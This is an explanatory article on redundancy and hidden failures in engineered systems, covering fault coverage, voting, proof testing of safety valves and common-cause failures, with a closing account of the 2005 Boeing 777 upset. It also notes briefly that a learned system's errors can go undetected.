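# Redundancy and Failure Detection When Failures Are Hidden

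## What are redundancy and hidden failures, and what does the ideal model assume?

Redundancy means having more units than a task needs, so that the system survives when some of them fail. Aircraft that cross oceans have more than one engine, and some spacecraft carry five guidance computers where one could do the work. Designers use redundancy because large systems made of imperfect parts would otherwise rarely work. If a machine needs all of its hundred parts, and each works with probability 0.99, the whole machine works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Better parts allow a larger machine, but Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) point out in *Principles of Computer System Design* that however small the chance that one part fails, a machine with enough parts becomes useless.

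A cooling system might have two pumps, either of which is enough on its own. Pump A circulates the water while pump B stands by. A hairline crack in pump A's shaft is a fault, which is a defect that can make a unit fail, whether or not it has done so yet. The pump may run for years with the crack. If the shaft breaks and the water stops, that event is a failure, because the pump no longer does what its users require. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until it puts the system into a wrong state, and active from then on. Whether something is a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Pump A's failure is only a fault in the cooling system, which fails only if pump B does not take over.

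For pump B to take over, someone or something must first notice that the flow has dropped (detection), then work out that the fault is in pump A and not in a valve further along or in the flow meter (localisation). Then someone has to open pump B's valve and start its motor (recovery). In a well-run plant this takes a minute or so, and a fitter mends pump A the same week.

Now suppose pump B fails. It is idle and only needs to be ready to start, so when its motor seizes in March, the water stays cool and no alarm sounds. The operators believe they still have two working pumps until pump A breaks in September. Pump B's failure is a hidden failure, meaning one that no person or equipment detects when it occurs.

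Practitioners have several words for this distinction. *Reliability and Availability* (2024), the 61508 Association's guide to the arithmetic behind industrial safety systems, uses the pairs "revealed" and "unrevealed", "diagnosed" and "undiagnosed", and "detected" and "undetected" interchangeably. Aviation rules use the term "latent failure" for a hidden failure. Saltzer and Kaashoek, however, use "latent" for a fault that has had no effect so far, like the crack in the shaft. The seized motor has already failed, so it is not latent in their sense.

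### The arithmetic of independent units

Suppose that each unit works, for as long as the task lasts, with probability p, and that the fate of one unit has no bearing on the fate of another. A k-out-of-n system is a system of n units that works as long as at least k of them work. It works with probability

R = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly i units work, and the sum runs over all the counts that are high enough.

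When one working unit is enough, as with the pumps, the system fails only if every unit fails, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If each unit fails with probability 0.01, two in parallel fail with probability 0.0001 and three with probability 0.000001. Each extra unit therefore cuts the risk a hundredfold, if the figures are right. Redundancy reduces the risk less when a task needs several units at once. The 61508 Association gives the example of a power supply with five units, of which at least three must run. The supply fails if three units fail, and there are ten ways to pick the three, so the probability of failure is close to 10(1 − p)³.

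| Units installed | Units the task needs | Probability that the system fails, if each unit fails with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.000298 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.00000397 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.00000985 |

These are probabilities for a task of fixed length. Redundancy helps much less over long periods. If units fail at a constant rate, adding a second unit in parallel lengthens the system's average life by only half. Saltzer and Kaashoek give a more extreme example, an aircraft with three engines that needs two to fly. Each engine lasts 6,000 hours on average. With three running, the first failure comes after an average of 2,000 hours and the second 3,000 hours after that, so the aircraft can fly for 5,000 hours on average, less than a single engine would last.

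Repair changes this. In their example, a mechanic can climb out on the wing and replace a dead engine in an hour. The aircraft now comes down only if another engine fails within that hour, and its average time in the air rises to 6 million hours. (For units with average life M and average repair time r, the formula is M²/6r.) So almost all of the long-run benefit of redundancy depends on repair, and the mechanic will replace an engine only if he knows it has failed.

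### Switching and voting

Like the pumps, computer systems often survive a failure by switching to a spare. *Imperfect Fault Coverage*, a chapter of the textbook *Dynamic System Reliability*, describes a pair of servers in which the standby goes online when the primary malfunctions. Under ideal conditions the pair works as long as either server works, which is the k-out-of-n formula with k = 1 and n = 2. But if no mechanism detects that the primary has failed, the standby never goes online, and the service is down even though the standby still works.

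Majority voting avoids the need to switch. Three units do the same job on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the output on which more than half of them agree. The arrangement gives the right answer if all three units are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives

R = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.999, this comes to 0.999997, so voting reduces failures from one in a thousand to three in a million. Voting helps only when each unit is more likely to be right than wrong. At p = 0.25, the majority of three is right about 16 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single unit.

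The formula has no term for detecting a failed unit. The voter forwards the majority of the three outputs and need not record which one differed. One unit can be dead for months while the output stays correct. During that time the system has no margin for another failure, because it needs both remaining units to be right. For p = 0.99, the probability that both are right is 0.9801, so the system is about twice as likely to fail as a single unit, even though it looks the same from the outside as it did before.

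Saltzer and Kaashoek regard masking failures without reporting them as one of the most common design mistakes. When fault-tolerant systems fail, they write, later analysis "invariably" uncovers several earlier failures that the system had masked and nobody had reported or repaired. They make the same complaint about a circuit that Claude Shannon and Edward Moore developed in the 1950s, in which four components replace one and the circuit keeps working if one of the four fails. The circuit masks the failure silently, so its owner cannot easily tell how much fault tolerance remains.

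A voter can identify the unit in the minority, so it could also raise an alarm naming that unit and ignore it from then on. With five units, plain majority voting needs three to work. If the voter ignores each dissenting unit, and the units fail one at a time, two are enough. If every unit also reports its own failures reliably, one is enough. For units that fail with probability 0.01, the k-out-of-n formula gives a chance of system failure of about one in 100,000 with plain voting, one in 20 million when the voter ignores dissenting units, and one in 10 billion when units also report their own failures. All three systems nominally have the same five units, though each self-checking unit may well contain two. The systems differ in how much they use the knowledge that something has failed.

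The majority formula is also only approximate for double failures, because it counts them all as losses. A shutdown system with three sensors can still work correctly if one sensor is stuck at "shut down" and another at "carry on", because their votes cancel and the third, working sensor decides the outcome. But if two units fail in the same way, the result is worse than an ordinary failure. The voter accepts the wrong output, and if it raises alarms, it sends the repair crew to the one unit that was right.

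### The assumptions, one by one

The hundredfold gains in the table hold under conditions that the formula leaves unstated. For the pumps they are these:

1. The failures are independent. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is legitimate only if the failure of pump A makes the failure of pump B no likelier. Two pumps from one factory may share a flaw, and one flood can stop both. The 61508 Association concedes that in practice nobody can claim independence, and keeps the theory as a useful approximation. (Whether redundant learned systems make the same errors is a question for later.)
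2. Somebody or something notices every failure at once. A flow meter does this for the running pump and does nothing for the idle one. Saltzer and Kaashoek advise designers to avoid rarely used components for this reason: a failure in a spare may go unnoticed until something else fails, and then there are two failures to cope with.
3. Whoever responds traces the failure to the right unit. Two units that disagree show that one of them is wrong and leave open which. A fitter may also pull out the wrong one, as repair staff sometimes do with the disks of a computer.
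4. The response works. The spare starts, and somebody repairs or replaces the failed unit before the next failure. In reality the store may be out of parts, or the replacement may itself fail within the hour.
5. The detector does not fail, and neither does the switch or the voter. The 61508 Association, in its example of three voting channels, supposes a voter so much more reliable than the channels that its own failures do not matter. Saltzer and Kaashoek would rather replicate the voter too, and leave the final vote to whatever uses the output. A three-engine aircraft, they observe, votes with its propellers.

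Switching and voting both rely heavily on independent failures, but they rely on the other assumptions in different ways. A standby pump helps only if detection, localisation and the switch all work when it is needed. A three-unit voting system can survive its first failure without detection, provided the voter works and the other two units are correct. It needs detection later, so that somebody restores the failed unit before a second one fails.

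Reliability engineers have long since moved beyond the ideal model. *Imperfect Fault Coverage* reports that the field has recognised since 1969 that the mechanisms for detecting, locating, isolating and recovering from a failure can themselves fail, and that a failure they miss may spread and bring down a whole system even when it has adequate spares. Engineers measure this with coverage, the probability that the system detects, locates and handles a failure once it has occurred. Models of common-cause failure, in which several units fail from one shared cause, relax the assumption that units fail independently. The ideal model is still the discipline's starting point, and it remains useful for showing how much redundancy would help if no failure stayed hidden.

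### Learned systems

A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data, rather than from instructions its designers wrote, as in a conventional program. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers mostly from aviation, rail and car companies, draws much the same contrast. To build a system that names the ships in photographs, for instance, developers collect many photographs labelled with the correct names, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system's parameters until its answers match those names as closely as possible. The trained system then computes an answer for any photograph it is given. The white paper lists several ways in which the result can differ from the function the developers wanted: the family of functions they chose may not contain that function, the training data are only a sample of the inputs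 the system will receive, and the optimisation may stop short of the best fit.

Any of these gaps can produce a wrong name for a photograph even when the hardware and code work as intended. The wrong name looks like a right one and arrives just as fast. By contrast, a broken pump causes a noticeable drop in flow, and a conventional program will often fail a check its developer included, such as a rule that ages can't be negative, and stop with a message. The developer of the ship-naming system can check that the answer is the name of a ship, but has no comparable rule for whether "ferry" is right for a particular photograph, since a reliable rule of that kind would already do the job the system was trained to do. Some failures of learned systems are still obvious, such as a crash or an answer in the wrong format. But when the answer is merely wrong, there may be no error signal, and unless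 somebody happens to know better, the failure is as hidden as the seized motor of pump B.

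## How much does redundancy lose when some failures are not detected?

Engineers first quantified missed failures in the 1960s, while designing computers that could repair themselves. *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems* (Bavuso, 1979) traces the idea of coverage to a 1967 study by Roth, Bouricius, Carter and Schneider for the United States Air Force. Textbooks tend to date the idea to a 1969 conference paper by Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems*.

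Arnold (1973), at Bell Telephone Laboratories, applied the idea to repairable duplicated systems in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*. Duplication is meant to ensure that it takes two faults to stop a system. Arnold pointed out that some single faults generally stop it anyway, and showed that even a small number of them can severely shorten the average time to failure and lengthen the expected downtime.

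Bavuso splits coverage, c, into detection, localisation and recovery, and its value is the product of their probabilities. If a system detects 99.5 per cent of failures, locates 99.8 per cent of those it detects, and recovers from 99.7 per cent of those it locates, then c = 0.995 × 0.998 × 0.997, or about 0.99. About one failure in a hundred is therefore not covered, even though each step is nearly perfect. Coverage can never exceed the detection probability, d.

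A single value of c also averages over many kinds of failure. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, built models for predicting c from how a system handles permanent, intermittent and transient errors, and from the events that can interrupt a recovery. When an error appears, a computer can retry the operation in case the error was transient, or it can switch out the suspect unit immediately. Retrying avoids removing healthy units, but it can make the system less reliable, presumably because a broken unit stays in service longer.

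### Units in parallel

Suppose n units run in parallel and any one of them can do the whole job. Each fails during the task with probability q, independently of the others. The system covers each failure with probability c, meaning it drops the failed unit and continues with the rest. An uncovered failure makes the whole system fail immediately, however many working units remain. This last assumption is severe, but Bavuso reports that analysts usually make it.

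By the end of the task a unit may still be working (probability 1 − q), it may have had a covered failure (probability qc), or it may have had an uncovered one (probability q(1 − c)). The system survives if there has been no uncovered failure and at least one unit still works. The probability of no uncovered failure among n units is (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ. That figure includes the case in which every unit has failed and the system has handled each failure correctly, which leaves it with nothing to run on. This case has probability (qc)ⁿ. Subtracting it gives the probability of survival, so the probability of failure is

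F = 1 − (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ + (qc)ⁿ.

Adding a unit lowers one part of F and raises the other. The term (qc)ⁿ is the risk of running out of units, and with q = 0.01 it shrinks about a hundredfold for each unit added. The rest of the formula, 1 − (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ, is the risk of at least one uncovered failure. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, as nq(1 − c), because an uncovered failure in any unit can bring the system down. With perfect coverage, F is qⁿ, the ideal formula for the pumps.

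The table gives the number of system failures per million tasks when each unit fails with probability 0.01.

| Units | c = 1 (ideal) | c = 0.999 | c = 0.99 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 298 | 2,080 |
| 3 | 1 | 31 | 301 | 2,998 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 40 | 400 | 3,994 |

With c = 0.99, a system with two units fails about three times as often as in the ideal case, one with three units 300 times as often, and one with four units 40,000 times as often. In the ideal case, each added unit lowers the risk of failure, but at c = 0.99 the risk is lowest with two units and then rises. At c = 0.999, a third unit is still worth adding, but a fourth is not. At c = 0.9, the second unit reduces the risk only about fivefold, and each further unit increases it.

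### Better detection or another unit?

An engineer with two units and a coverage of 0.99 could spend money on a third unit or on better detection. The third unit would be a waste of money, because it raises the failure rate from 298 per million to 301. Raising coverage to 0.999 lowers the rate to 120 with the same two units, provided that localisation and recovery keep up with the better detection. Doing both lowers it to 31, because the third unit reduces failures once the system rarely mishandles one.

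There is also a limit to how much better detection can help. Even with perfect coverage, a pair has 100 failures per million because both units may fail. At c = 0.999, adding a third unit helps more than perfecting detection in the pair.

The break-even point follows from the formula. Going from n units to n + 1 adds about q(1 − c) to the risk of an uncovered failure, and removes nearly all of the risk of running out of units, which was about qⁿ. So for systems that already have two or more units, another one helps only if 1 − c is smaller than about qⁿ⁻¹. With q = 0.01, a third unit is worth having if the system mishandles fewer than about one failure in a hundred, and a fourth if it mishandles fewer than about one in 10,000. (For a second unit the condition is that c exceeds one half. Below that, two units are worse than one.)

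More reliable units make the condition harder to meet. If q is 0.001, a third unit needs coverage above about 0.999. At c = 0.99, adding one raises the system's failure rate from 21 per million to 30. Reliable units seldom all fail, so almost all the remaining risk comes from uncovered failures, and an extra unit adds to those. Amari, Dugan and Misra studied the optimal number of units in *Optimal Reliability of Systems Subject to Imperfect Fault-Coverage* (1999).

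Flight control needs coverage far above any in the table. Wu derives the same approximation, nλT(1 − c), in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, where λ is the failure rate of a unit and T is the length of the mission. The approximation holds when uncovered failures dominate, and raising coverage from 0.99 to 0.999 can then cut the probability of system failure by a factor of ten. In one of Wu's examples, four computer interfaces each fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, the mission lasts an hour, and c is 0.992. The system fails with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. If coverage were perfect and any one interface were enough, the probability would be 10⁻¹⁶, about thirty billion times lower.

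Bavuso expected aircraft computers to need a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹, ideally over ten hours. Four units with the same failure rate could meet that requirement only if the system mishandled no more than one failure in four million.

Bavuso also describes a 1978 experiment by Nagel that gives some idea of how hard detection can be. Nagel simulated a very simple computer down to its logic gates, fixed one gate connection at a time at "one" or "zero", and ran six small programs to see whether the output went wrong. Between 36 and 59 per cent of the faults made the output wrong, depending mainly on which instructions the program used and how often. These percentages are not values of c, because a fault that leaves the output unchanged has done no harm to that program, and a real aircraft computer has other detectors. But comparing outputs during ordinary work can reveal only faults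 in the parts of the computer that the work uses.

### Coverage that changes as units fail

The formula for F uses the same c for every failure, which Myers (2007) calls element-level coverage in *k-out-of-n:G System Reliability With Imperfect Fault Coverage*. Myers argues that the right model depends on how the system selects among its units. Element-level coverage suits a system in which each unit has its own coverage value, for instance because each has a built-in self-test.

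Fault-level coverage, in which the chance of handling a failure depends on how many failures came before it, suits systems that vote. With three units, two good ones can outvote a bad one. Two units that disagree produce no majority, and a single unit has to check itself. Wu gives coverage values from test data for the computer interfaces of a flight control system: 0.992 with four units intact, 0.99 with three, 0.89 with two that compare their outputs, and 0.75 with one that monitors itself.

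To calculate the effect, write c₁ for the probability that the system handles the first failure, c₂ for the second, and so on. After i failures the system is still running only if it has handled all of them, with probability c₁c₂…cᵢ. The chance of exactly i failures is the usual binomial term, so if one working unit is enough,

F = 1 − Σ C(n, i) (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ qⁱ c₁c₂…cᵢ, summed from i = 0 to i = n − 1,

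where the product is 1 when there have been no failures.

Suppose that voting among three or more units handles a failure with probability 0.9999, that comparing the last two identifies the bad one with probability 0.9, and that q is again 0.01. A system with two units fails 2,080 times per million tasks, one with three units 34 times, one with four 4.4 times and one with five 5.0 times. The third and fourth units help a great deal because they delay the point at which the system has only two disagreeing units to compare. The fifth delays it further, but the system was already unlikely to get that far, and the extra chance of a voting error adds more failures than the delay prevents.

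Myers's later paper, *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008), reports much the same pattern. For fairly reliable units and a wide range of realistic coverage values, the best number of units is two under element-level coverage and four under fault-level coverage. Adding more units than that makes the system more likely to fail. An engineer who picks the wrong model could therefore install two units too many or too few.

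The best number of redundant units can depend on a very small difference in coverage. In Wu's flight control system, the risk is proportional to n(1 − c), which is 0.22 for two interfaces per channel, 0.030 for three and 0.032 for four. Two is clearly worse, but three is only slightly better than four. If the tests had given a coverage of 0.993 for four interfaces instead of 0.992, four would have been better.

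A third kind of model, performance-dependent coverage, is for systems whose working units also check for failures. For example, several computers may share the ordinary workload and monitor one another. When a fast computer fails, the others have less time for checks, so coverage depends on the remaining capacity as well as the number of failed units.

Time matters for a single controller too. In the second part of the same work, Wu treats coverage as usually rising while the controller gathers measurements, up to the last moment it can still act. In a system that changes quickly, the controller may have to act on a poor diagnosis. Wu also proves that, other things being equal, a stricter standard of acceptable performance cannot raise coverage and may lower it, since fewer responses then count as a recovery. So a value of c applies to a detector in a particular system with a particular job,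 and an engineer cannot assume it holds for a different system or job.

### A pair with repair

Over months and years, most of the benefit of redundancy comes from repair. Suppose a system has two units and needs only one to work. Each unit fails at a constant rate λ, and a crew completes repairs at rate μ, so the average repair takes 1/μ. The system covers the first failure with probability c and otherwise goes down at once. If it covers the failure, it runs on one unit until the crew finishes the repair or the other unit fails.

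Write T₂ for the average time to system failure when both units are working, and T₁ for the average when only one is. Then

T₂ = 1/(2λ) + cT₁

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + (μ/(λ + μ))T₂.

With two units running, the average wait for a failure is 1/(2λ), after which the system has probability c of continuing with one unit. With one unit running, the average wait for either a repair or a second failure is 1/(λ + μ), and the repair comes first with probability μ/(λ + μ), which puts the system back where it started. Substituting one equation into the other gives

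T₂ = (λ(1 + 2c) + μ) / (2λ(λ + (1 − c)μ)).

Suppose λ is 0.0001 per hour, so a single unit lasts 10,000 hours on average, a little over a year. Suppose μ is 0.1 per hour, so a repair takes ten hours.

| Coverage c | Average time to system failure (hours) | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 million | 572 |
| 0.999 | 2.5 million | 286 |
| 0.99 | 456,000 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 50,000 | 5.7 |

If one failure in a hundred goes undetected, the pair loses more than nine-tenths of its life, because double failures are so rare. One of the two units fails about every 5,000 hours, and the chance that the other fails during the ten-hour repair is about one in 1,000. With perfect coverage, the pair survives about 1,000 failures before losing both units. With c = 0.99, ten failures in 1,000 go uncovered and about one more ends in a double failure, so the pair lasts for only about 91 failures. Uncovered failures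 now disable the pair about ten times as often as double failures do, which illustrates Arnold's point about critical single faults.

Faster repair helps little when coverage is imperfect. Cutting the repair time from ten hours to one would raise the average life from 5.0 million hours to 50 million with perfect coverage, but only from 456,000 hours to 495,000 with c = 0.99. Even instant repair could not raise the latter past 1/(2λ(1 − c)), which is 500,000 hours, because the crew never gets the chance to respond to an uncovered failure.

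Covered failures also reduce availability. Trivedi, Sathaye and colleagues (1990), in *Should I add a processor?*, found that even a small reconfiguration delay stops a system's availability from rising steadily with the number of processors. Suppose that every failure in the example interrupts service for 30 seconds, that coverage is otherwise perfect, and that each unit has its own repairer. A system with two units is then down for about 84 seconds a year, one with three for 79, and one with four for 105. The fourth unit mostly adds interruptions, because the third has already nearly eliminated the time when all units are down at once.

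### Is an uncovered failure always fatal?

All of these results depend on the assumption that one uncovered failure brings the system down. This assumption is reasonable when a unit's output takes effect before an error can be corrected. If a computer moves an aircraft's control surface the wrong way and nothing stops it, the aircraft may go out of control even though the other computers still work. The assumption also holds for the pair of servers when the primary's failure goes undetected, at least if system failure means an interruption of service.

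The assumption is wrong for pump B, because its seized motor did no harm until pump A broke. The harm from such a failure depends on how long it stays hidden.

Voting shows how large the error can be. Three units with q = 0.01 and a perfect voter give a wrong output in about 298 tasks per million, even if nobody ever identifies a failed unit. Someone who took the lack of detection to mean c = 0, and then applied the formula for F, would get 29,701 per million, a hundred times too many. (By coincidence, 298 is also the figure for a pair of units with coverage 0.99, so three units that vote blindly are about as good as two that are well watched.)

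Pessimism of this kind can distort a design, because an estimate that errs on the safe side for each option may still rank the options in the wrong order. Bavuso compared two versions of the Fault Tolerant Multiprocessor, an aircraft computer, one with eight memory modules and the other with ten. Both needed at least two modules working. The version with ten had a higher calculated probability of failure over ten hours. But the analysts had counted any second failure during a recovery as the loss of the whole system, partly to cut the model from about ten million states to 865. The real machine could recover from many double failures, and Bavuso writes that relaxing the assumption would shift the results in favour of more redundancy.

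A formal result partly supports calling such estimates cautious. Analysts often replace the details of fault handling with a single instantaneous probability c, and *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage* shows that the resulting reliability is a lower bound on what the more detailed model gives. This doesn't establish whether an uncovered failure is fatal in a given plant or aircraft, because the result is about how to represent fault handling.

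The formula for F can also be too optimistic because it leaves out false alarms, in which the system discards a healthy unit, and shared flaws that make units fail together. Wu lists false alarms among the risks of managing redundancy.

A simple correction uses the fraction f of uncovered failures that bring the system down. If the rest only leave a dead unit that does not interfere with the others, then for a single task of fixed length one can replace 1 − c with f(1 − c) in the formula. With c = 0.99 and f = 0.1, the result is the same as for c = 0.999, and the best number of units rises from two to three. An engineer therefore needs an estimate of f as well as c before deciding whether to add a unit. For equipment that stays in service for years, this substitution overestimates reliability, because the dead units remain hidden and nobody repairs them.

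## What does a failure cost while it lies hidden?

Pump B's motor seized in March, but this did the plant no harm until pump A broke in September. If a fitter had tried to start pump B in August, the plant would have avoided that harm. Many protective devices also sit idle until they are needed. For example, a valve that must shut off a gas pipe after a leak may stand open for years, and a valve that has stuck open looks exactly like one that works. The failure does harm only if a leak occurs before somebody discovers the fault.

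Engineers rate such a device by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that it does not work when it is needed. If leaks can happen at any moment, the PFD is the fraction of time the valve is stuck. Operators keep that fraction down with proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal failures that normal operation does not show. For example, they might close the valve once a year to see whether it moves.

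### The average over a test interval

Suppose the valve fails at a constant rate λ, and a crew tests it every τ hours and repairs whatever it finds so quickly that the repair time can be ignored. Just after a test the valve certainly works. After t hours it has stuck with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. In the 61508 Association's *Reliability – Effects of Proof Testing* (2024) this appears as a saw-tooth curve: the probability climbs from zero to λτ, drops back to zero at the next test and starts to climb again. The average is half the peak:

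PFD = (1/τ) ∫ λt dt, from t = 0 to t = τ, which is λτ/2.

A valve with a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour lasts 114 years on average. If it is tested once a year (τ = 8,760 hours), its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about one demand in 230. If failures were detected immediately and took ten hours to repair, the valve would be out of action for only 10⁻⁵ of the time. Hidden failures are no more frequent, but they make the valve unavailable for over 400 times as long. A self-diagnostic device that detects 90% of failures would reduce the PFD to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from the 10% that the device misses.

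Now fit two valves one behind the other, so that either can stop the gas. If they fail independently, both are stuck t hours after a test with probability (λt)², and the average over the interval is

PFD = (1/τ) ∫ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3.

In the example this is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or one demand in 39,000. Squaring the single valve's PFD would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low because the crew tests both valves on the same day. Both are therefore most likely to have failed in the same weeks, just before the next test.

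Testing the valves six months apart removes this effect. When one valve has gone t hours without a test, the other has gone t + τ/2. Averaging λ²t(t + τ/2) from t = 0 to t = τ/2 gives 5(λτ)²/24, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 37.5 per cent less than before for the same number of tests. The 61508 Association finds that the advantage grows with the number of units, though it describes the benefits as "on paper".

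The same reasoning covers any k-out-of-n system, and *Shock model*, a set of notes on maintenance, gives the general formula. If m = n − k + 1 failures disable the system and all components are tested at the same time, the PFD is about C(n, m)(λτ)ᵐ/(m + 1), ignoring common-cause failures. If two of three sensors must work, the PFD is therefore about (λτ)², three times that of the pair of valves, because any of three pairs of failures disables the system.

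All of these figures depend on λ, which engineers seldom know well. The 61508 Association warns that failure rates for similar components often differ from the norm by up to a factor of three in either direction. An error of that size changes the single valve's PFD threefold and the pair's ninefold.

### Failures with a common cause

The two valves may come from the same faulty batch, or the same dirt in the gas may jam both. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction β of failures hits every unit at once, while the rest remain independent. For a pair with simultaneous tests, the 61508 Association's *Reliability – Fault Tolerant Systems* gives

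PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The second term is the PFD of a single valve that fails at the rate βλ, because a common cause disables both valves at once. With β = 5 per cent, independent failures contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and common causes 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Common causes thus account for nine-tenths of the PFD, though they make up only one in twenty of each valve's failures. Adding the second valve reduces the PFD by a factor of 18, compared with 171 under the ideal formula.

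Adding more valves would hardly help, because the term βλτ/2 remains however many there are. This limits the improvement over a single valve to a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here. A third valve would lower the PFD only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, whereas testing the pair every six months would lower it to 1.15 × 10⁻⁴.

Staggered tests do almost as well without extra testing, if the crew tests the other valve as soon as it finds one stuck. A common-cause failure then lasts only until the next test of either valve, which halves its contribution and brings the total to 1.24 × 10⁻⁴.

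### Tests that miss some failures

A yearly test may show that a valve moves without showing that it would seal against full pressure. Suppose that the test finds 90 per cent of failures, and that the other 10 per cent stay hidden until somebody replaces the valve after 20 years. The 61508 Association calls these residual failures and treats them like any other undetected failure, with the service life in place of the test interval. For one valve,

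PFD = 0.9λτ/2 + 0.1λ(20τ)/2 = 2.9 × λτ/2.

The valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1.3 × 10⁻², which is 2.9 times what it would be with a perfect test. Failures that the test misses are one-ninth as common as those it catches, but they last 20 times as long, so they account for more than two-thirds of the PFD.

Leaving common causes aside, the probability that both valves are stuck is the square of the probability for one valve. Averaged over the 20 years, it is (λτ)² × (0.27 + 0.92 + 1.33), or about 2.5(λτ)². The 0.27 comes from two failures that the test can find, the 0.92 from one that it can find and one that it misses, and the 1.33 from two that it misses. The perfect test gave 0.33(λτ)², so the probability is now about 7.5 times as high.

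The pair's PFD rises more than a single valve's because the pair fails only when both valves are stuck at once, so its PFD is roughly the product of the two valves' PFDs. Any factor that multiplies the time each valve spends stuck is therefore squared. Squaring 2.9 gives 8.4, a little more than the true figure, because testing both valves on the same dates raises the ideal pair's PFD a third above that product, but raises it only about a fifth here.

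A 20-year average also doesn't show how the risk grows. In the first year, the pair's PFD is the same as it would be with a perfect test. By the twentieth year, it is more than 17 times higher, even though each valve has either passed or been repaired at every test.

The table collects these results, as failures per million demands.

| Yearly tests | One valve | Two valves, independent | Two valves, 5% common causes |
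|---|---|---|---|
| Find every failure, same day | 4,400 | 26 | 240 |
| Find every failure, six months apart | – | 16 | 120 |
| Find 90% of failures, same day, 20-year life | 13,000 | 190 | 810 |

(The last figure assumes that 5 per cent of the missed failures have a common cause too.)

Testing more often helps only with failures that a test can find, and each test costs money. *Shock model* adds up the hourly cost of tests, repairs and accidents, so an operator can choose the interval with the lowest total. For a single unit, the best interval is close to √(2C/(Hfλ)), where C is the cost of a test, H the cost of an accident and f the rate of demands. If a test of the valve costs £1,000, an accident costs £10 million and a leak occurs once in ten years, the best interval is about 4,200 hours, or nearly six months.

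### How hidden failures use up a voting system

A voting system works continuously, so its hidden failures wait for a second failure and not for a demand. Suppose three computers run under majority vote with a perfect voter, each fails at rate λ, and nobody ever repairs one. The probability that a computer still works at time t is e^(−λt). Putting this into the majority formula, 3p² − 2p³, gives

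R(t) = 3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt).

The area under this curve is the average life, 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ). A single computer lasts 1/λ on average, so the three together last a sixth less than one alone, the same result as for the aircraft that needs two of its three engines.

Early on, though, the voting system is far more reliable. If a computer lasts 10,000 hours on average, the probabilities are as follows.

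| Hours without repair | One computer has failed | The voting system has failed | The voting system works, but with one computer dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 23% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 34% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 69% | 26% |

The advantage is 34-fold at 100 hours and less than fourfold at 1,000, and it disappears at about 6,900 hours, when each computer has a 50% chance of having failed. It shrinks because more systems lose their margin over time. After 1,000 hours, nearly a quarter of them are running with no margin left, as the last column shows.

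Checking all three computers every 100 hours and replacing any that have failed raises the average time to system failure from 8,333 hours to about 340,000.

### The Boeing 777 upset of 2005

In 2005, a Boeing 777 bound for Malaysia suffered an in-flight upset after its equipment tolerated a failure that nobody repaired. The fullest account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007).

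The aircraft's reference unit supplied motion data to the flight computers and autopilot. It contained six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, and could keep working if a part in any of these groups failed. A secondary unit with four accelerometers served as a backup.

On 13 June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most accelerometers fail by reading zero, but this one gave a high reading. The reference unit detected the failure, stopped using the accelerometer's data and logged a maintenance message. The failure was not hidden in the strict sense, but the crew received no warning, and no rule required the airline to replace the unit. Boeing told the ATSB that the message meant only the loss of an "extra" part, which was included so that operators could defer maintenance, and that operators acted on the message for economic rather than safety reasons.

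A processor in the same unit failed in November 2004, and a gyroscope failed in May 2005. The log already held a message from the 2001 failure, and neither later failure added a new kind of message, so the log did not show that there had now been three failures.

Meanwhile, the unit's software had an error. Each time the aircraft's electrical system restarted, the part of the software that chose sensors for the flight controls lost its record that accelerometer 5 had failed. The information was still in a maintenance memory, but the start-up routine did not read it. Every version of the software contained the error, but other functions suppressed it in version 3 until the manufacturer revised those functions in 1998 to make workshop repairs easier.

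On 1 August 2005, 18 minutes after the aircraft left Perth for Kuala Lumpur, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it and, in the same step, readmitted accelerometer 5. Within a fraction of a second, the reference unit was sending out readings of violent acceleration in all three directions, marked as valid. The aircraft, climbing through about 36,500 feet on autopilot, pitched up to 18 degrees and rose to about 41,000 feet. Its speed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning sounded. The displays showed the aircraft close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed.

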